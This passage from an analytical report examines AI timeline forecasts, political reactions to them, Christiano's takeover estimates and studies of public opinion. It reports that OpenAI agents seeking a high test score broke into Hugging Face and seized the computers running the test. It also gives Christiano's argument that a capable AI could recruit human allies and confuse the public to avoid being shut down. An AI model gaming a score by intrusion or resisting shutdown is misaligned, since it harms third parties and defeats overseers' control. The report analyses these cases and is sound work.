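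The reasons for the changes are more reassuring. The group moved its forecasts later in December 2025 mostly because it lowered its estimate of how much AI would help with research before automating it. It moved them earlier in November 2026 mostly because METR found that this help was much larger than expected. The two largest revisions therefore came mostly from changing the same important estimate, of a quantity nobody had measured well in 2025. The group was correcting that estimate as better evidence appeared rather than following the mood of the field.

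The group may still have overcorrected. Suppose someone believed the old model's 4%, and thought METR would report an acceleration this large 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. That person should now give it a 25% chance, or 59% if they had started at 15% to allow for the model being wrong. The group accepted METR's estimate almost at face value, which implies that they either had little confidence in the model or have a lot of confidence in a report whose best evidence is hidden.

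Lifland's change is the hardest to justify. In August he gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027, which suggests that he gave SAR, a harder milestone, at most about a 15% chance by the end of that year. Moving from 15% to 55% requires evidence seven times as likely if SAR arrives by the end of 2027 as if it doesn't. METR's report is strong evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company on tasks that a computer can check, but much weaker evidence that AI will be able to replace the researchers a year later. The disagreement between OpenAI's task data and Anthropic's scores bears on that second question. A reader who trusted the group's August dates has good reason to bring them forward, but probably not all the way to 2027.

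## How dated forecasts entered public debate

Dated forecasts of human-level AI entered public debate through interviews and testimony, and officials seldom repeated them. The two open letters that made AI risk a political subject in 2023 gave no date, and neither did the declaration that 28 governments signed that November. By November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton was preparing to tell heads of government about a forecast of 18 months.

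### Letters, a hearing and a summit in 2023

The Future of Life Institute (2023) published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wrote that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and asked whether society should risk losing control of its civilisation, but they didn't say when that might happen. The letter had more than 1,100 early signatories, according to Taylor (2023) in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*. One of them was Elon Musk, who had incorporated xAI about two weeks earlier.

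The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the extinction statement on 30 May. In 22 words, Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and several hundred others said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no date, which made it easier to sign, since people who expected AGI in five years and people who expected it in fifty could both agree with it.

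Reporters got dates by asking individuals, as CBS and the New York Times did with Hinton that spring. But other outlets often left out the dates when they picked up the story. The day after the New York Times published its interview, Taylor quoted Hinton as saying that chatbots "soon may be" more intelligent than people, but gave no number of years.

At the Senate hearing on 25 July, Bengio said human-level AI might be a few years or decades away, and Amodei warned of large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said in his opening remarks that several witnesses had put the worst biological dangers two years away, and that the time might be shorter. In September, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, but Congress never passed it.

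The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In a speech a week earlier, he read out the extinction statement, added that some experts thought this would never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. The Bletchley Declaration refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but gives no year. The Government Office for Science used 2030 only as the setting for five planning scenarios. In one of them, a company has built something close to AGI, and in another, AI has fallen short of expectations.

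| 2023 | Date for human-level AI in the text | What officials repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | None | In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament shared some of its concerns and called for a global summit |
| Extinction statement, May | None | Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in speeches |
| Senate hearing, July | "A few years or decades", from Bengio | Blumenthal repeated a date for biological dangers |
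| Bletchley Declaration, November | None | Governments agreed on the wording themselves |

Officials in 2023 had little reason to quote a date for human-level AI, because experts disagreed by decades and a politician who named a year would have had to defend it. A predicted date for biological attacks was more useful to Senator Blumenthal because it concerned a specific harm that a law could address and fell within a senator's term.

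In a May 2025 speech on the EU budget, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that AI had been expected to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that the Commission now expected this in 2026. She was arguing for a budget that could respond faster to change. Scientists who asked her to withdraw the claim pointed to Commission documents that relied on statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. This is the clearest case of an official adopting company forecasts, though few company heads had been so definite, and she left out their caveats.

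### The calls to slow down in 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They gave no date, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't call for a stop or a pause. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes the request as preparation for future coordination.

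By November, a Townhall opinion article, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), described the employees as urging the industry to "pace the frontier", when they had asked for the means to do so later.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei considered the 2023 pause letter premature because the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents or carry out cyberattacks. Amodei compared studying the dangers of those models to learning human psychology from bacteria.

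The Anthropic co-founder had changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He hoped that slowing down could give "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

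The "extra year or two" is the length of a delay, not a date for reaching the critical level. His essay of the previous January comes closest to giving one. Fortune (2026) reported then that he expected AI as capable as all humans within two years, or by January 2028. If that is also the critical level, it was 16 months away when he asked for the slowdown. A one-year delay would stretch those 16 months to 28, which requires cutting the pace of progress to 57%. A two-year delay would stretch them to 40, which requires cutting it to 40%.

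METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast as before October 2025, so a cut to about half speed would only return it to the earlier pace, which few people at the time thought was slow.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on limits to unchecked progress, and governments would then seek an agreement that included China. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella also supported the essay, according to Townhall. In November, Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejected the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

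### The refusals

Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown within a day of the September essay. At his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said wouldn't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). The next day he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

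Around the same time, Jensen Huang of Nvidia put Trump on speakerphone at a technology conference in Los Angeles. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* quotes him as saying that AI wouldn't take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Trump denied that the event would happen at all, rather than offering a later date or a lower probability than Amodei's, so better evidence about its timing wouldn't necessarily have changed his answer.

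Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes Trump's refusal to his view of AI as a contest with China and to a belief among his allies that the warnings were overblown or self-serving. Congress was divided and had done little. The reaction in China was also hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep an American monopoly.

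Trump's later statements were less consistent. At the end of September he brought the companies to the White House to sign a voluntary safety accord. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that he told CBS's *60 Minutes* the same month that he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, as long as the country didn't fall behind China. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which gives him a political reason to sound more flexible.

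### Christiano's new estimates

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. He later led safety work at the US government's AI agency, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto on three nights from 9 November, speaking only for himself.

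In the transcript by Christiano and Wiblin, he begins with what he calls his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

Christiano had also given estimates in 2023, in an April post about the risk and an October interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

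| Event | 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely powerful AI | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | About one in three within a year, if nobody slows down |
| AI takeover | 22%, with no deadline | "High risk" within three years; about even odds if developers go as fast as possible |
| Loss of control within a year | None given | Closer to 10% than to 1% |

Christiano's 2023 figures for powerful AI imply a chance of about 2.6% a year until 2030, so his 2026 figure of one in three is roughly 13 times as high. But the two forecasts concern different events. In 2023 Patel had asked about AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of solar collectors around a star. In 2026 Christiano was discussing superintelligence able to overthrow a government, which may be easier. The 2026 figure also assumes no slowdown. These differences explain some of the change but probably not most of it.

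His estimate of the total danger changed much less than his estimate of its timing. In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover at 22%. In 2026 he gave an even chance, but only if developers take the fastest and easiest route, and he hoped the real chance was much lower. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year at full speed, and half of those cases end in takeover, the chance of a takeover is about 17%. This roughly agrees with what he told Patel, that the one-year risk at full speed was significantly more than 10%.

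In Zvi's account of that second interview, Christiano gives two recent reasons for expecting faster progress: AI's performance on research in mathematics and computer science, and METR's finding about Anthropic. He also admits that his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress than had occurred, and that this was already clear a year earlier. METR's report can't explain the whole change in his view, because he was warning of "meaningful risk" in the very near term two months before METR published it (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

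In the lectures, Christiano relied heavily on the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents were trying to get a high score on a test and ended up controlling the computers that ran it. He thought this followed nearly the same path as an attempted takeover, except that the agents hadn't treated people as obstacles or aimed at full control. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's argument that a more capable system could recruit human allies and confuse the public about who was responsible, which would make it hard for a government to shut it down. The attack is good evidence about what agents will do to get a high score, but much weaker evidence about when they will be able to beat a government.

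Christiano said he had no quantitative model behind his numbers and no similar past cases to consult, so they were his opinion. He also said that much of the risk lay more than a year away. Headlines mostly left out these caveats. He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the lectures accurately and at length, but the book's subtitle reads that AI "will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim. Suppose a listener has a 30% chance of dying in an AI accident, 20% from heart disease, 18% from cancer and smaller chances of everything else. AI is then her most likely cause of death, although she will probably die of something else.

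### One forecaster moves another

Hinton, who co-founded the organisation that runs the lectures, introduced Christiano on the first night. Two days later, he contrasted his own ten-year warnings with Christiano's 18 months and called the shorter figure "terrifying". He was about to address the leaders of the 27 EU countries in Dublin, and Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying he would tell them "and we'll see how they react."

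Hinton said plainly that Christiano had influenced him, which forecasters seldom do, and his account is better evidence of cause than the order of events. Christiano wasn't his only source, since people at the big companies had already told him they expected superintelligence within a few years. Hinton also condensed what he had heard. The lecture opened by giving three years for a high risk of takeover and six to 12 months for a meaningful risk, so "18 months" summarizes a range of risks. A takeover is also a different event from AI becoming smarter than people.

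The leaders reacted mostly by talking about investment. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, von der Leyen said afterwards that Europe needed at least €500 billion for "tech sovereignty", and described plans for seven very large AI computing centres. The leaders also discussed safety, and the Greek site InfoCom lists elections, children's rights, cyberattacks and international cooperation on advanced systems among their subjects. They agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027, twelve weeks later. That interval is about a quarter to a half of the six to 12 months in which Christiano saw meaningful risk.

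Nobody can tell from the summit what effect Hinton had, because the leaders might have said the same things without him. They had set the agenda before he heard the lectures, and had also invited the head of the French AI company Mistral to discuss competitiveness.

An official who listens to several alarmed experts can easily count the same evidence more than once. Kokotajlo's group, Ajeya Cotra and Christiano all cited METR's report in November, and Hinton was passing on Christiano's view. Mother Jones describes the field as a small world, noting that Cotra and Christiano are married. Suppose an official starts with a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028, and each expert's warning is three times as likely if superintelligence is coming by then as if it isn't. Four independent warnings would multiply her odds by 3⁴, or 81, and raise her estimate to 90%. If all four depend entirely on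 one report, her odds should only triple, which raises her estimate to 25%. The right estimate is somewhere in between, because each expert also had other reasons for alarm.

Deference can still be reasonable. Hinton knows that Christiano has spent far longer on the question, and a person who ignored better-informed colleagues would forecast badly. But officials should ask each expert what they would have believed without hearing from the others.

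### Getting AI onto the agenda

The European parliamentarians' letter of April 2023 is good evidence that the pause letter affected politics, because they mentioned it and made a specific request a few weeks later. Sunak's speech shows that the extinction statement influenced how he described the risk. The speech doesn't prove that the statement caused the summit, although he announced the summit about a week after the statement came out. Governments would have paid attention to AI anyway, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared in the preceding months.

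Other influences on politicians are even harder to rule out. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that President Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and an aide said the film had given him more to worry about. Biden signed a long executive order on AI that October. Historians could know the order of the letters, hearings, chatbots and film without knowing which of them mattered.

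In 2026, events probably shaped the debate more than forecasts did. US officials had already restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI before employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. In November, Trump's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks by AI, a problem that AI agents had already demonstrated.

The White House accord is better evidence of a causal link. According to Townhall, the companies agreed in the accord to embed outside evaluators, the same unusual arrangement that Amodei had proposed in his essay 17 days earlier. The companies helped shape the accord, so the essay could plausibly have influenced policy through them. But that influence would have come from his proposal, which officials could have adopted whether or not they believed his dates.

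In September polls cited by Townhall, a majority wanted an immediate halt to superintelligence development and 63% thought the technology could destroy humanity. The polls came after the Hugging Face attack, a much-publicised resignation at Anthropic and Amodei's essay, so they can't show how much each one affected opinion.

### Encouraging a race

A forecast that AGI will arrive soon can persuade people to slow down, but it can also persuade them to hurry. A company that pauses for six months has plenty of time to recover if AGI is ten years away, but if AGI is one year away, the pause may decide who builds it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July many lab leaders thought a slowdown might be needed, but no lab could slow down alone without risking falling behind.

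OpenAI's founding is the best-documented example. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through their lawsuit. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, had probably done more than anyone to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky's work had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funding.

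Altman is describing what caused events he took part in, although he may have enjoyed teasing a critic. His account also concerns warnings that AGI was possible and important. Neither message shows that a particular date made the founders act.

J. D. Vance, the US vice president, came closer to reacting to a date. In a May 2025 interview, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027* and was worried. When Douthat asked about slowing down, Vance wondered what would happen if the United States paused and China didn't. He presumably held that view of China and preferred racing before he read the scenario, and reading it didn't change that preference.

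The people asking for a slowdown accept part of this logic. Amodei wants tighter limits on selling chips to China so that it doesn't overtake during a slowdown. Christiano, in Zvi's account, worries that if a company builds a dangerous system and holds it back, spies might steal it, and the company would then face a less cautious rival with the same system. He concludes that developers should slow down before they have something that dangerous, until their security is good enough. Each of these arguments gets stronger as the date gets nearer, so a short timeline doesn't by itself determine which policy a government should choose.

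### When a date passes

Many people expect a failed forecast to make the next warning less believable. In January 2026, Fortune reported Amodei's latest date and noted that not all of his earlier predictions about AI's effects had come true, but said he had been largely right about capabilities. Huang made a much harsher version of this argument against Hinton in September.

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 failed, but this did him little visible harm. A year later, his main rivals endorsed his essay within days. Reports may also have made the failure less obvious. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, a higher figure than Anthropic itself gave for May. His rivals could also see progress in their own models similar to that in his unreleased ones, so their reaction may be weak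 evidence of how voters or senators judge a missed date.

The evidence about weather warnings is better because they are frequent and researchers can count the false ones. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American regions in 2009 and found that tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. The regions might have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that false alarms were the cause.

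In 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn ran an experiment in which people used temperature forecasts and advice to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Participants trusted the advice less when it produced many false alarms. Adding the probability of freezing improved both their trust and their decisions. This suggests that forecasters of AGI should give probabilities, because if AGI has not arrived by 2029, a listener who heard "30% by 2028" has less reason to feel deceived than one who heard "by 2028". The comparison is imperfect because participants got feedback after every decision, and people will not get such repeated feedback on the arrival of AGI.

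Undated warnings avoid this problem. The extinction statement gives no date by which it could be proved wrong, so its signatories can still cite it in ten years. But officials can't use it to decide whether a law has to be ready in one year or twenty.

### Experiments on public opinion

Critics of the 2023 letters often said talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain to read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

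People who read headlines warning of AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants in every condition were much more concerned about present harms. Because the study assigned headlines at random, its results are evidence of the headlines' causal effect, and the sample was large enough to detect fairly small effects.

The experiment measured what readers said immediately after seeing a few headlines, so it doesn't show whether months of repeated warnings would have a different effect. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments limited time, so discussion of extinction could still displace other subjects there even if it doesn't do so in people's minds.

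In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how people respond to different forecast dates for transformative AI, using a survey of 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Hoes and Gilardi had not varied the date of the catastrophe in their study. Menon and Zhang's participants read that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group got no such forecast. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but hardly changed when they expected jobs to disappear or how much they supported government measures such as retraining.

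This experiment is the most direct evidence that a date alone does little to move public opinion, but it could have missed modest effects. With about 610 people in each group, a difference of less than eight percentage points in support for a policy would often look like chance. The participants read about jobs, and did so before AI agents had hacked anyone. No experiment seems to have tested whether a warning about extinction or takeover is more persuasive when it says "within three years" than when it says "this century".

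Such an experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could give people versions of the same passage from Christiano's lecture that differ only in the number of years, then ask which policies they support and how much they trust the speaker. Asking them again after an early date had passed would also show how much a failed forecast reduces the speaker's credibility.

### The charge of hype

Critics have called timeline talk hype since at least the pause letter. Within days of its publication, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known paper about the risks of language models replied that the letter exaggerated what AI could do. They thought it drew attention to imaginary powerful minds and away from the companies that were exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power.

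By 2026 the accusation was more often about money. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when he published the September essay, and Alberto mentions readers who considered that essay "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". Executives do have the commercial incentives described above, and a warning that a product might soon overpower governments also implies that the product is remarkable.

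Amodei's defenders can point out that he wants to be noticed. Axios describes his January essay as an attempt to jar people and start a public debate, which is what someone would do if he sincerely thought the danger was close. His requests are better evidence of his sincerity than how alarmed he sounds. Letting outside evaluators into Anthropic is a burden on the company. Restricting China's access to chips helps Anthropic's business as well as his stated aim, so that request isn't evidence either way.

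Commercial motives are a poor explanation for what some of the others said, though these people could all be sincere and still be wrong. Christiano sits on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, and he described OpenAI's own agents as having followed the early steps of a takeover, which is unlikely to help sell them. Many of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* presumably own shares in their companies and would gain from faster progress.

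Mother Jones reports a better objection, based on evidence rather than anyone's motives. The sceptics it describes take AI's abilities seriously but note that recent gains came with enormous increases in money and computing power that may not continue. They also share Naam's doubts about test scores. The article adds that even most people who fear a takeover think the worst risks are years away, not months.

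Hoes and Gilardi found that readers didn't stop caring about present harms, contrary to one part of Gebru and Bender's complaint. Their results don't show whether the forecasts exaggerate AI's abilities, which was another part of the complaint. By 2026, AI had some of the abilities that had seemed exaggerated in 2023, including breaking into other companies' computers. A forecast that a takeover could follow within a year goes well beyond that and needs separate evidence.
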